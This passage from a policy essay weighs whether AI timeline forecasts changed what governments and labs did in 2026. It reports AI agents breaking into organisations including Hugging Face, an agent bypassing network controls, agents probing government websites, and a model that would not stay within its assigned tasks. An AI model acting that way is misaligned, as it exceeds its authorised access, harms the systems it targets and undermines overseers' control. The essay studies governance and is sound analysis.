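Anthropic's earlier policy led it to build safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, and it kept them. But the company could maintain those on its own. The promise to pause would have been much harder to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before it was tested. A government that treats a voluntary commitment as a forecast of the company's behaviour should assign a high probability to the parts that are easy to keep and a much lower one to the parts that are hard.

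California's SB 53 now requires leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has published a separate one to comply. Anthropic says the law leaves developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures, so requiring a framework does not by itself restore the promise to pause.

The EU code is stricter on paper. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, although they write the criteria themselves. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed clauses that let a company go ahead because a competitor is deploying an unsafe system. It told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A company that believes it is in a race may often consider its circumstances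 exceptional, so the AI Office should define the term before a company invokes such a clause.

Anthropic also changed how it defines its thresholds. One old threshold for automated research was met by a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new one is met by a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In May 2026, version 3.3 also revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Better definitions are welcome, but nobody can score forecasts about a threshold after the company drops it. Companies that redefine a tier should keep reporting to the AI Office on the old one until the date they predicted for it has passed.

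## Judging whether forecasts changed what regulators and companies did

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but it paused some training that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

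A forecast influences a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. Forecasters had warned for years that AI systems might escape control, so they could claim some credit for the pause, but nobody can observe what would have happened that summer without their forecasts. Evaluators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. The weakest kind is a citation in an official text. An official's own account is somewhat better, and tracing the events that led to the decision, while considering other causes, is better still. An experiment gives the strongest evidence.

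### Citations in official texts

A citation proves that whoever drafted a text knew about a forecast and thought it respectable, but the decision may have come before the forecast.

The best example is probably the European Commission's use of work by Epoch AI, a research group that counts large AI models. The Commission cites Epoch in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, and the research may have helped officials settle on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But the Commission wrote that document to explain a number legislators had already agreed, so it could have cited the research even if the research had no influence on the threshold. The British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit and a Dutch government paper on generative AI also cite Epoch, but neither citation is linked to a rule.

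The Government Office for Science cites METR's time horizons and writes that such advances have "materially shifted risk assessments". This connects a measurement to a changed judgement, but the office does not say what anyone did differently as a result.

The absence of a citation proves even less about a forecast's influence than a citation does. Ministers' speeches rarely have footnotes, and officials may rely on confidential briefings. The people who negotiated the summit declarations may well have read forecasts they did not cite.

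### What officials say about themselves

The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its first set of scenarios "widely across government" to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". The office runs the workshops, so it is well placed to know, but it is also describing its own product and does not name a policy that changed as a result. A department can spend a day on the scenarios, conclude that its plan copes with all of them, and change nothing. The exercise may still be worth the money, but in that case the department has used the scenarios without their influencing a decision.

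The most famous personal account comes from US Vice President JD Vance, who told Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had appeared on Douthat's podcast six days earlier, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

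Some people who worry about AI counted it as a triumph that Vice President Vance had discussed a pause in AI development without dismissing it. Others thought *AI 2027* had failed, because he still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Vance did not say that the scenario had changed his mind about anything. He also made the argument about China in an interview with Glenn Beck, reported by TheBlaze, where he put the American lead at "probably 12 months, maybe two years" and warned that the United States might never regain it.

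Vance has remained uneasy about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his remarks about some uses of AI with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might affect policy. The interview is therefore good evidence that a forecast reached the vice president, which very few do, but it provides almost no evidence that the forecast changed US policy.

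Accounts like these can overstate or understate a forecast's influence. One official may praise a forecast to look far-sighted, and another may not mention an outside group whose work persuaded the minister. Even honest people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

### Tracing a decision

A researcher can better judge whether a forecast changed a decision by reconstructing what the decision-makers knew and when they knew it. A forecast they received after deciding cannot have caused the decision. Even if they received it earlier, the researcher still has to ask whether something else would have led them to the same choice.

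The EU's rules for general-purpose AI show why the order of events matters. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not cover such models, but the final AI Act has a chapter on them. Member states began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November in the middle of the negotiations. ChatGPT is the usual explanation for the change, and it probably explains why the subject became so prominent, but it cannot explain why the drafting started. Both before and after its release, the negotiators were reacting to technology that already existed, so no forecast is needed to explain what they did.

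OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 are the best-documented case so far:

- Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. On 20 July, the company found that they were probably responsible.
- On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.
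- On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

The break-in came first and could explain everything that followed. But OpenAI's statement of 7 August was a kind of forecast, because the company acted on what Astra might be able to do before it was sure. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level.

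Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have paused work on Astra without the break-in. But somebody at the company had expected models to reach the critical level. OpenAI had defined that level and written down what to do about such models years before any of its own came close. That expectation probably influenced the response, even if the break-in determined its timing.

### Experiments on the public

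An experiment can separate a forecast's effect from other influences by randomly choosing who receives it. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most relevant one. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth read no forecast.

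Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs to AI. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the fourth group, which had not read one, but no difference in policy preferences.

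UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press article on the study, reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found that date more believable. They ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026, one of the earlier dates, was less than two years away. They did not measure how credible people found each forecast, so it is unclear whether people disbelieved the earlier dates or believed them without becoming more worried.

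If the four groups were the same size, each had 610 people, and the difference between any two groups on an evenly split yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a small effect of the date, but it would probably have detected the large rise in support that some campaigners expect from a short deadline.

Other kinds of forecast may work better. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told US workers the probability of losing a job to automation, which changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. Workers may care more about the risk to jobs like their own than about the year in which AI in general becomes transformative. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to be sure.

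A frightening forecast can also discourage political engagement. ScienceBlog describes a British experiment in which 1,202 people considered a future where AI either destroyed more jobs than it created or did the opposite. Those given the bleak version reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage with AI politically. According to the article, the effect was very large, which is a reason to wait for a replication.

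A registered trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, may provide more evidence. It received ethics approval from Cornell in June 2026 and is due to survey 1,500 people. With 250 people in each main group, the margin of error on the same kind of yes-or-no question would be almost nine points.

### Experiments on policymakers

No published experiment appears to have given policymakers different dates for advanced AI and measured what they did. One of the two closest studies tested legislators on AI but did not involve forecasts, and the other tested negotiators on forecasts about subjects other than AI.

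For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received expert information about AI, some received a story, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story than in the control group. One story was about competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

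These percentages are relative, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 34% more would be 13.4%. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention rather than votes. The result still matters to forecasters, because a carefully sourced probability may attract no more interest than an account of one man's arrest.

At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues recruited 217 policymakers, including eight heads of delegations, for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. Each policymaker estimated how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100. They then saw climate model projections for a specific emissions path and estimated the probabilities again for that path.

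About 19% of the policymakers at the conference adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and another 61% moved towards it. On average, though, the policymakers stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the forecast. A comparison group of 140 business students started with similar beliefs and moved further towards the forecast. Active negotiators moved less than the other policymakers, possibly because they were reluctant to depart from their country's position.

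The researchers showed some policymakers only the average and range of the models' results, and showed others a dot for each model as well. Those who saw the dots generally ended up closer to the scientific forecast. An AI panel could similarly try printing each member's estimate.

The median policymaker in the study gave an 8% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The conference then adopted an agreement to hold it "well below 2°C". Governments can therefore agree on a target their own negotiators expect to miss, so a researcher cannot infer what delegates believe from the text they sign.

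### Why companies and governments acted in 2026

Forecasts may have prompted action, or served to justify positions people already held. They may also have mattered little compared with incidents and competition. The decisions of 2026 partly support each possibility.

| Date | Decision | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government issues an export-control directive, and Anthropic withdraws its model Fable 5 | Anthropic had published its safety assessment of the model on 9 June |
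| 27 July | An EU law postponing duties for high-risk AI takes effect | The UN panel had described faster progress on 1 July |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Both had disclosed break-ins by their models |
| September | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent had got round network controls, and the new model had done badly in safety tests |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord | Company heads had called for a slower pace |

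The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI while experts were reporting faster progress. If forecasts were the main cause of its decisions, it should have tightened the rules instead. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new start dates for the high-risk duties as December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards companies needed were late, so a practical problem outweighed the forecasts.

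The delay to the high-risk duties is weaker evidence against forecasts than it seems, because those duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while most of the forecasts were about the most advanced models, which have separate rules. The same law also banned AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026, so legislators moved faster on a harm people were already suffering than on harms they expected.

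There are clearer signs that people used forecasts to support positions they already held. At a hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described its rogue machines as a form of AGI and called the nightmare scenario a "wake-up call for Congress". The clip was not evidence of when AGI would arrive. He was arguing against sending data to China, and he warned that China would use AGI for surveillance (U.S. Congress, 2025). The AI Now Institute similarly argues that claims about AGI are central to companies' pitch to investors.

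It is hard to prove in any one case that an official quoted a forecast to justify a policy they had already chosen, because an official who changed their mind after reading the forecast would quote it too. The test is whether officials reconsider their policy when the forecast changes, and few have left a record clear enough to check.

Incidents and new models best explain the timing of events. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a familiar pattern in which a company releases a "frighteningly powerful model" and officials scramble to respond. A week later, the US government issued its directive against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "unpredictable approach" to overseeing advanced AI. The government's response would probably have looked less improvised if it had planned around forecasts.

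OpenAI's second pause also followed an incident, though news reports disagree about which one. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that bypassed network controls on 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Companies run such tests to predict how a model will behave after release, so OpenAI acted on a prediction before the public suffered any harm. The prediction covered one existing model over the following months, which makes it much easier to trust than a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

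In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. A staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for a slower pace. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. His case was partly a forecast, because this self-improvement matters mainly for what it could lead to.

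Anthropic's leaders and staff had expected rapid progress for years, so that expectation alone cannot explain why the calls for a slower pace came in September. The break-ins, however, were new. Competition limited what the companies did next, as both released models within days of the calls.

The White House accord of 29 September is the hardest decision to explain. Trump had rejected guardrails earlier that month, but then signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The incidents, the companies' own proposals and his talks with China could each have contributed. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so he may also have seen it as an easy way to avoid regulation. No forecast changed that month in a way that would explain his reversal.

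Short-range predictions based on tests of existing models therefore affected decisions in 2026. There is no comparable sign that a published forecast of when AGI would arrive did so. Longer-range forecasts may have helped earlier, when companies wrote their safety frameworks and governments set up testing institutes. People were able to use those frameworks and institutes when the incidents occurred.

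### Do policymakers need dates?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, once told people worried about AI that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their time, because many good policies do not depend on exactly when a capability arrives. He has since changed his mind, and now argues that most policymakers will not act unless a situation seems urgent, so if it is urgent, somebody has to explain why credibly. He cites the neglected warnings about pandemics before COVID as an example.

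Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the danger is already close enough to act on, and that a policy that has to change with every new estimate is a poor one. They also argue that dates lead people to quibble about the forecast instead of discussing the evidence behind it. Their critics reply that this reasoning works for people who are already convinced, but most of the officials who would have to act are not.

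In Menon and Zhang's experiment, telling the public that AI would arrive sooner did not make them want more action, which counts against the simplest version of Brundage's argument. But his actual claim is narrower. It concerns policymakers who are given a credible explanation, while the experiment gave ordinary adults a short text.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* takes a position between the two. It argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down a date, but that people can still plan for a wide range of dates. This probably suits governments best, because they can run several policies at once. A reporting rule is useful whether dangerous models arrive in 2028 or 2045. Timing matters more for a security upgrade that takes 18 months to build, because it won't be ready when needed if work starts too late.

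*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains which policies can go ahead without a settled forecast by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone requiring developers to register models or report incidents, because those requirements produce the missing evidence.

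Casper and colleagues criticize California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among others. Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". They compare such demands with the tobacco industry's calls for more research in the 1960s, which delayed regulation for decades. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it does not show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, have a serious reason for rejecting probabilities of AGI risk, which is that there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Someone who accepts that reason can still support incident reporting.

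Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and check which ones governments had adopted by February 2025. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They call the burden of extra paperwork "practically negligible" beside the risks of AI. That is reasonable for a register, but it understates the work of independent risk assessments, which would take up a lot of skilled people's time. A year after vetoing a more demanding bill, Newsom signed SB 53, a process rule that relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

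Forecasts can also guide research. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it. The prediction led people to look for the damage. Even if no minister read it, an AI forecast would be worth the effort if it led a testing institute to measure the right capability a year earlier.

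### What failed predictions cost

Warnings that do not come true make later ones less persuasive. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, calls this the "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Advocates had used the danger of AI-designed pathogens to get politicians' attention, and some politicians concluded that the risk was more urgent than the evidence justified. When studies suggested that current models added little to the risk, the advocates lost credibility. Leicht writes that most had hedged carefully in their own documents, but people remembered the dire scenario from short meetings and press reports.

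The pathogen warning looks more credible now than it did in 2024. The Government Office for Science writes that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025, citing an Anthropic finding that they could "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse". A warning that comes too early can alarm people without cause and then make them slower to listen when the risk arrives.

*AI 2027* had a similar problem. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reports that one of its creators moved the date back, and that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, reacted angrily. Marcus had criticised the scenario from the start as "a work of fiction". Its creators had called 2027 their single most likely year and given somewhat later medians. But they put 2027 in the title, which more people would see than the full probability distribution.

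Even good forecasters will issue some warnings that don't come true. If they issue five independent warnings and correctly give each a 20% chance of coming true, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none will. An official who heard the warnings without the probabilities would conclude that the forecasters were hopeless. Putting the probabilities in writing would let officials see that the result was unremarkable. Scoring forecasts in public would also help, because officials would see the hits as well as the misses.

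Leicht recommends that governments build expert institutions early and leave the most contested rules until the risks are more tangible. He argues that early rules impose burdens immediately, while their benefits stay invisible for years. But in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he also criticises advocates who propose politically impossible policies and assume that a future shock will make them possible. The events of 2026 support him on both points. The break-ins made AI safety far more prominent, but the White House still agreed only to a voluntary accord.

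### A convincing study of influence

A good study would test real policymakers on decisions they are about to make. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, Zelizer (2018) showed that this is practical by randomly assigning state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center that he had met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. That is too few people for most experiments, but pairing each legislator with each bill gives about 1,200 combinations, which helps a lot even though one person's answers are not fully independent of each other.

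For AI, researchers could run an experiment using two forecasts from the latest AI Impacts survey. One group of officials would read that surveyed researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2042, and another that they gave an even chance of machines doing every occupation by 2098. A third group would read a briefing about AI with no date. Both forecasts are real survey results, so nobody would have to invent one, and everyone could see both dates afterwards. Each official would write down their own forecast and preferred policy before reading, to show whether they followed the forecast or merely used it to defend a view they already had.

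The researchers would have to assign whole delegations to each version, because colleagues talk to each other, and this limits the sample size. If all 193 UN member states took part and the researchers compared just two versions, each version would go to about 96 delegations. On a yes-or-no decision, the study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, and would probably miss a smaller one. Asking each delegation about several decisions, as in Zelizer's study, would make smaller differences easier to detect.

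The outcome should be something that commits money or political capital, such as a vote, a budget line or the number of staff a ministry assigns. Support in a questionnaire commits neither, so it is too weak a measure. The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance and check the ministries' budgets a year later, since an effect that vanishes within a week would hardly matter. They should also log every major AI incident and model release in between. If another break-in happened halfway through, officials in every group would hear about it, and the researchers could see whether those who had read the earlier date responded differently.
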